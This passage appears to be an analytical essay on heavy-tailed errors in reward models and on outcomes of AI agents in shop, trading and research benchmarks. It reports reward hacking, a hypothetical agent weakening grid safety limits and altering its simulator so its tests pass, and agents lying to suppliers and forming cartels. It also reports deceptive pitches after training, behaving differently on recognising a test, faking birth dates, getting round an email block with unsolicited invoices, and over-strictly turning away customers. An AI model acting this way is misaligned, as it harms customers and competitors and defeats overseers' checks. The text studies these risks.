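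El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system. The user's taste gradually shifts towards what the system shows, and the measure underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting reached 56,539 on the goal, but the setting that scored highest on the measure reached only 986.

Dependence between error and true value can also help. When errors multiply the true value, as they often do in cost-effectiveness estimates, better interventions tend to have larger errors. If true values and error factors are both log-normal, the highest estimates need the largest discounts, but a higher estimate still points to a better intervention, so stronger selection keeps finding better interventions even though the error has a heavy tail. To predict the effect of selection, an agent therefore needs to know which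 kinds of option get the largest errors, as well as how heavy the two tails are.

### The tails of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores of two open reward models were heavy-tailed. One had 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, had 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by another language model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on the random strings, which were ambiguous. The Hill plot for the written texts never levelled off, so it showed no sign of a heavy tail.

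Kwa and colleagues also used an optimisation method to search for strings that Starling would score highly. The strings it found were so improbable that producing the best of them 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats, and doing so would have raised the average score by less than 0.03. An optimiser could raise the average far more with the same 13 nats by favouring ordinary texts that score highly.

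These results suggest that the errors had light tails too, since a heavy-tailed error would usually make the score heavy-tailed. But a sample of 16,000 texts is too small to rule out very rare errors. Even if none of the sampled texts had a huge false score, as many as one text in 5,000 might have one, and training can go through far more texts than that.

Later measurements support both the original result and this caution. Zhang and colleagues write that common open reward models still look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a language model to exploit weaknesses in a reward model, the scores developed a much heavier upper tail. They used a second reward model, not used in training, as a rough check on quality. Under a KL penalty, the second model's scores rose and then fell while the exploited model's scores kept rising. Under a Rényi penalty, the second model's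 scores rose and then levelled off.

Zhang and colleagues also made scores heavy-tailed artificially by raising their size to a power as high as 10 while keeping the sign. This doesn't change which answer scores higher, so an agent that picked the best of 100 answers would still make the same choice. But training responds to the size of scores as well as their order, so the scale developers choose affects what a system learns, as it does when they clip rewards. Under a KL penalty, quality again rose and then collapsed, which shows that a heavy tail can do harm even if the ranking of answers stays the same.

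A light tail doesn't guarantee success either. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that optimising a reward model too hard makes true performance decline. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because value and error depend on each other, since answers with very high errors may have features that people dislike. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as needless length and flattery, which earn high scores without making answers better. Training finds and amplifies such features, so the errors that arise during training are not a random sample. According to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), identifying when optimising a reward model is safe is still an open problem.

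### Capable agents with misspecified goals

A capable agent with a flawed goal can do serious harm even if no outcome can be extremely good or bad. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), true rewards lie between −1 and 1. Harm arises in this model because a capable agent can choose among an enormous number of outcomes, and most of them are bad.

Marklund and colleagues compare two robots. One moves at random, so it falls over and does no harm. The other is extremely capable and pursues a randomly chosen goal, so it may change the world in ways disastrous for people. They also imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns rewards for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut down equipment when a sensor reading is too high. The agent could therefore raise its score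 by loosening the safety limits and changing the simulator so its code still passes, but this would risk a much larger blackout.

Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true goal that a safe measure must contain. In simplified form,

information ≥ d / p.

Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. The quantity d is larger when the required performance is further above what an agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary goal. The designer has to divide by p because a safe outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it, so the measure has to identify many alternatives.

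How worrying this is depends on how much information is required. With a required performance of 0.5, a level of 0.01 for an arbitrary goal and a p of one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is far less data than developers already use. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement could be much larger, because it might take terabytes to specify one acceptable future in detail and a measure might have to cover millions or billions of them. But their first theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, and they argue that the requirement would still be very large. The case for catastrophe therefore depends mostly on how well a system can generalise from the examples it has seen.

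They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose an agent starts from a harmless policy and pays a KL penalty for leaving it. Under a mild condition, even with very little information about the true goal, there is some measure that the agent can optimise, at the right strength, to do better than the harmless policy. The example with false bonuses has the same pattern, with the best result at about 140 options. The theorem proves that a good stopping point exists but gives no way to find it.

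Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers can't calculate a measure's error or its tail in advance, because they can't write down what they really want as a formula. They regard harm from strong optimisation as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. They are right that developers can't write down the goal, but people can still judge results by examining a sample of high-scoring outcomes to see whether quality still rises with the score. These checks cover only the level of optimisation already tried and the faults people can notice, so they support increasing optimisation gradually better than they support a fixed limit.

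### Whether value or error supplies the tail

If a measured outcome is heavy-tailed, at least one of V and X must be heavy-tailed too, but you can't tell which from the scores alone. Suppose measured cost-effectiveness is log-normal with σ = 1.4, so the best of a hundred interventions looks about 27 times as good as the median. If the estimates are perfect, it really is about 27 times as good. If true values and errors contribute equally to the variance of the logarithm, it is probably about 5 times as good. If the measured differences are all due to error, it is no better than the rest. The measured distribution is the same in all three cases. The spreadsheet errors in the deworming estimate show that the estimate for a single intervention can be off by a factor of almost 100, but they don't show how common such errors are.

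Profit and revenue have the same ambiguity. At Bing, both the better ad headlines and the bug that spoiled search results raised revenue dramatically. A firm's profit can also leave out costs that fall on others and risks that have not yet led to a loss. These omissions may be largest for the most profitable actions.

For citations, researchers can estimate how much of the tail arises after publication. In Golosovsky's model of physics papers, most of it does, so much of the measured tail may reflect attention rather than merit. But attention in this model mostly amplifies the appeal a paper already has, so highly cited papers would still tend to be better than average. The error in a measure also may not always have a heavier tail than the value being measured. For patents, estimates of monetary value are more unequal than citation counts.

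To find out whether high scores come from true value or from error, an agent needs a separate, more careful measurement of its top-scoring options. This can help far more than a larger search. In the earlier power-law example with μ = 2 for value and 1.5 for error, about 9% of options with scores above 100 have a large true value, so an agent that examines 50 of them closely has about a 99% chance of finding at least one. If μ for value is 3, only about one in a thousand of these high-scoring options has a large true value, and examining 50 would probably find none.

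A second measure can also help if its errors are independent of the first one's. In the example with false bonuses, suppose two measures each give a false bonus to one option in 1,000. An agent that judges each of 10,000 options by the lower of its two scores has a 1% chance of encountering an option with two false bonuses, and its choice has an expected true value of 3.8. Averaging the two scores wouldn't work, because one huge bonus would still dominate the average. Taking the lower score also fails if both measures share a fault, for example because two charity evaluators copied the same faulty spreadsheet.

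## AI agents scored on sales, profit or research results

AI agents should provide the best evidence on how heavy-tailed outcomes are, because developers can start an agent from the same position many times and record every result. Nobody can do that with a firm or a scientist's career. But most published tests run each agent between one and six times and report an average, which can't show a tail. Adding a standard deviation hardly helps with so few runs, because none of n results can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from their average, even if the underlying distribution has infinite variance. That limit is 1.4 for three runs and 2 for five.

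### Simulated shops

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, in which it ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Its final net worth averaged $2,218 and was $476 in its worst run. It made money in only three runs, so those three must have averaged nearly $3,400. In its shortest run, it tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived, announced that the business had closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee continued. A person who played once finished with $844.

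Breakdowns like this one caused most of the gap between good and bad runs. The simulation can't produce an extraordinary success, because it multiplies each product's base sales by factors for price, season and weather, and caps sales at what the machine holds.

A larger simulation shows the ceiling more precisely. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, put each agent in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 days, with 40,000 yuan to start. The expected number of purchases per day at a machine is

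L · W / (L + W),

where W measures how attractive the products and prices are, and L is a fixed limit for that machine. Raising W from L to ten times L increases expected purchases only from 50% to 91% of the limit. A random log-normal factor with σ of about 0.56 then multiplies each day's demand. This factor is technically heavy-tailed, but a machine holds at most 200 units, so all 20 together can't sell more than 4,000 a day however well the agent manages them.

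Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, later released *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers that overcharge or go out of business. The table shows some results from the two newer simulations.

| Simulation and agent | Runs | Average final result | Published spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra | 5 | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 5 | 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
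| AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 309,350 yuan | standard deviation 34,090 |
| AutoVend, Kimi K3 | 3 | 91,520 yuan | standard deviation 41,750 |

Andon Labs doesn't report medians or the best and worst runs on its leaderboard, and doesn't define the ± figure. If that figure is a standard error, the standard deviation is about 2.2 times as large. Even then, each of Claude Opus 5's five runs must have ended below twice the average.

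All 15 AutoVend runs ended above the starting capital. GPT-6.1 Sol's three runs all beat a simple rule-based program, but none of the other 12 did. The program's result varied by 1.1% when Shi and colleagues changed the random seed, whereas each agent's results varied by 11% to 46% with the seed held fixed. Most of the spread therefore came from the agents' inconsistency rather than from random customer demand.

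An agent may also behave differently in a simulation than in a real shop. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test and assumed a supplier's closure was a staged trap, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model placed only small orders, bargained weakly and ranked 12th.

### Real businesses

Selling to real customers removes the artificial ceiling, but tests with real money have been few and short. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. This was a single run, so it can't show how much results vary. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that a second phase went better. By then the shop had a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and additional roles, so nobody can tell which change helped.

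Customers can also cause failures that a simulation leaves out. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked another AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock.

In December 2026, Andon Labs published the result of every business in a larger test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours, and all 15 businesses lost money.

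| Model | Average | Median | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$89 | −$64 | −$18 | −$254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$203 | −$134 | −$95 | −$503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$256 | −$273 | −$130 | −$311 |

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude made 11 of the 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, mainly because it spent little on advertising. Claude's same-day funeral programmes had the highest revenue, $338, but also the largest loss, so an agent that chose among the 15 businesses by revenue would have picked the least profitable one.

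Fifteen losses don't show that such businesses lose money on average, because a sample that small could easily miss a rare large profit. But a profit large enough to change the average was hardly possible in 77 hours, especially because the rules required delivery within 24 hours and banned unsolicited messages to potential customers. The heaviest tails in the outcomes of firms and start-ups come from years of growth, and no published test of an AI-run business has lasted that long.

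### Trading and research

Trading profits have no such ceiling. If a trader borrows enough to hold ten times its stake, a 10% rise in price doubles the stake and a 10% fall wipes it out. Five such gains in a row, each reinvested, multiply the stake by 32. A trader that sells short, betting on a fall, can in principle lose far more than its stake, although exchanges usually close the position first.

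The best-known test with real money is Alpha Arena, in which the research lab Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks in late 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances:

- Qwen3 Max: $12,231
- DeepSeek: $10,489
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: $5,799
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: $5,445
- Grok: $4,208
- GPT-5: $4,126

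The average loss was 30% and the median loss 44%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a 63% loss for GPT-5, slightly more than the 59% implied by the balance ForkLog reported. Each model had one run, and all six traded in the same market during the same weeks, so the results contain less information than six independent ones would. They show no sign of a heavy tail, but one could easily fail to show up in six results over two weeks.

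Research results also have no obvious upper limit, and citations and patent values suggest a heavy tail. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each system designed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments for all of them. For comparison, 24 researchers with experience in the relevant fields each spent 4 to 16 hours reading up on the topic, then worked with the same coding agent, computing budget and time limit. At least two researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt set the human standard.

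Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the human standard, which is roughly the best of three researchers on each task. This figure summarises all eight tasks, so it doesn't show how much single attempts vary. How impressive it is depends partly on the tail of human performance. If human efficiency followed a log-normal distribution with σ = 1, the best of thirty researchers would typically be 3.3 times as efficient as the best of three, which is more than the model's lead. With σ = 0.3, the best of thirty would be only 1.4 times as efficient. The test also measures efficiency on tasks that people chose in advance, so it doesn't show how often a system makes a discovery worth a thousand ordinary ones.

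### Deception in exchange for sales, votes and attention

An agent can sometimes raise its measured result at other people's expense. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers each chose one. The simplest training method taught the model to imitate the more popular pitch, so the selection was only between two options. A second method, text feedback, also taught the model to predict the customers' comments. Similar tasks used campaign messages and social media posts.

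After training, the models usually beat their untrained versions more than half the time. The highest win rate was 7.5 percentage points above an even split. Human judges also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for deception and other harm. The table shows the share of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

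| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

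These rates rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts.

The headline figures make the link between success and deception look closer than it was. El and Zou write that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that gave Llama the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. The two headline figures for elections come from different models. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% under the simpler method even though its sales hardly changed, so training may have caused some of the deception without increasing sales.

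The harm was fairly frequent and mostly small. For example, one pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material, and one post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the source gave it as at least 78. The check recorded whether a message had a problem, but not how serious the problem was. A dangerous falsehood that appeared once in 5,000 pitches would probably not have appeared in a test with 1,024 products.

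### Profit targets and rules

Andon Labs looked for similar behaviour in its shop simulations, where agents must maximise their final bank balance. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or made the number up on purpose. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages from six solo runs per model and found that all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. Each lie again did little harm, but the agent could repeat it with every supplier.

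Price-fixing was much more frequent. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games against other agents. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Higher profit didn't always come with worse conduct. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs never found it lying. Opus 4.8 fits the expected trade-off between profit and conduct better, because it behaved better than its predecessors and earned less (Andon Labs, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Opus 5.5 stopped forming cartels and also earned less than Opus 5, but the drop was in solo runs, where it had no rivals to collude with. These comparisons are between different models, so they can't show how much a profit target by itself changes an agent's conduct.

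Make Me a Million-Bench combined a profit target with explicit rules for dealing with customers. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it didn't yet have and twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date. GPT-6.2 Astra interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers it could have served in time.

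The most uneven result came from a test with few rules. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing from customers and sent 2,797 emails, many of them spam. One model, Qwen 3.8, had set up a service that checked software code. When its email provider blocked further messages, it billed strangers through a payment service, because those invoices also reached people by email. Its 50 invoices totaled $12,350, which was 41 times its starting money and more than 99% of the value of all unsolicited invoices in the test.

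The spam messages were frequent and each was minor, but one of the seven agents accounted for nearly all the money invoiced. Bottleneck Labs voided every invoice, so the $12,350 is the amount the agent billed, not the amount anyone lost. Each model was run only once, so the test can't show how often Qwen 3.8 would do this.

### Bounded stakes and many copies

Most tasks that people delegate to AI agents today probably have limited stakes. An agent that drafts an email, fixes a small bug or restocks a machine can save or waste only a limited amount of time or money, and someone can usually correct its mistakes. For such tasks, the average result of a few runs is a reasonable guide, and a million copies will produce about a million times that average. Searching through thousands of copies for the best vending-machine manager would also gain little, because customer demand limits what even a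 perfect manager can sell.

The opposing argument is that rare outcomes a small test would miss become almost certain to occur when many copies of an agent are running. Suppose an agent causes a $1 million loss once in 10,000 runs. A developer who tests it five times has a 99.95% chance of never seeing the loss, but 100,000 runs would produce about ten such losses, or $10 million in total. Copying the agent doesn't make the tail of outcomes for a single run any heavier. Similarly, the increase in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches with text feedback, though only 0.3 percentage points, would mean about 3,200 more misleading pitches per million.

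Copies of one model also share its weaknesses. If thousands of them read the same misleading web page, they may all make the same mistake on the same day. The average loss per run might be no higher than if the mistakes were independent, but the total loss would be near zero in most years and very large in a few, so an owner couldn't rely on losses to average out across runs.

Even if nearly all tasks have bounded stakes, the few exceptions can account for most of the expected losses. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 tasks lose $1 on average and never more than $100, while losses on the remaining task follow a Pareto distribution with μ = 1.3 and a minimum of $1,000. The rare tasks would account for about 80% of expected losses, but a test of 100 randomly chosen tasks would have a 90% chance of including none of them.

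The bounded-stakes argument is therefore convincing for an agent only if something limits what it can do. A small budget isn't enough. Qwen 3.8 ran an ordinary small business with $300, yet it could bill strangers for any amount until the people running the test stopped it. Limits on payments, messages and the number of people an agent can contact would bound the harm more reliably. They would also prevent some rare large gains, which would matter little for an agent running a vending machine but could matter a lot for one doing research.
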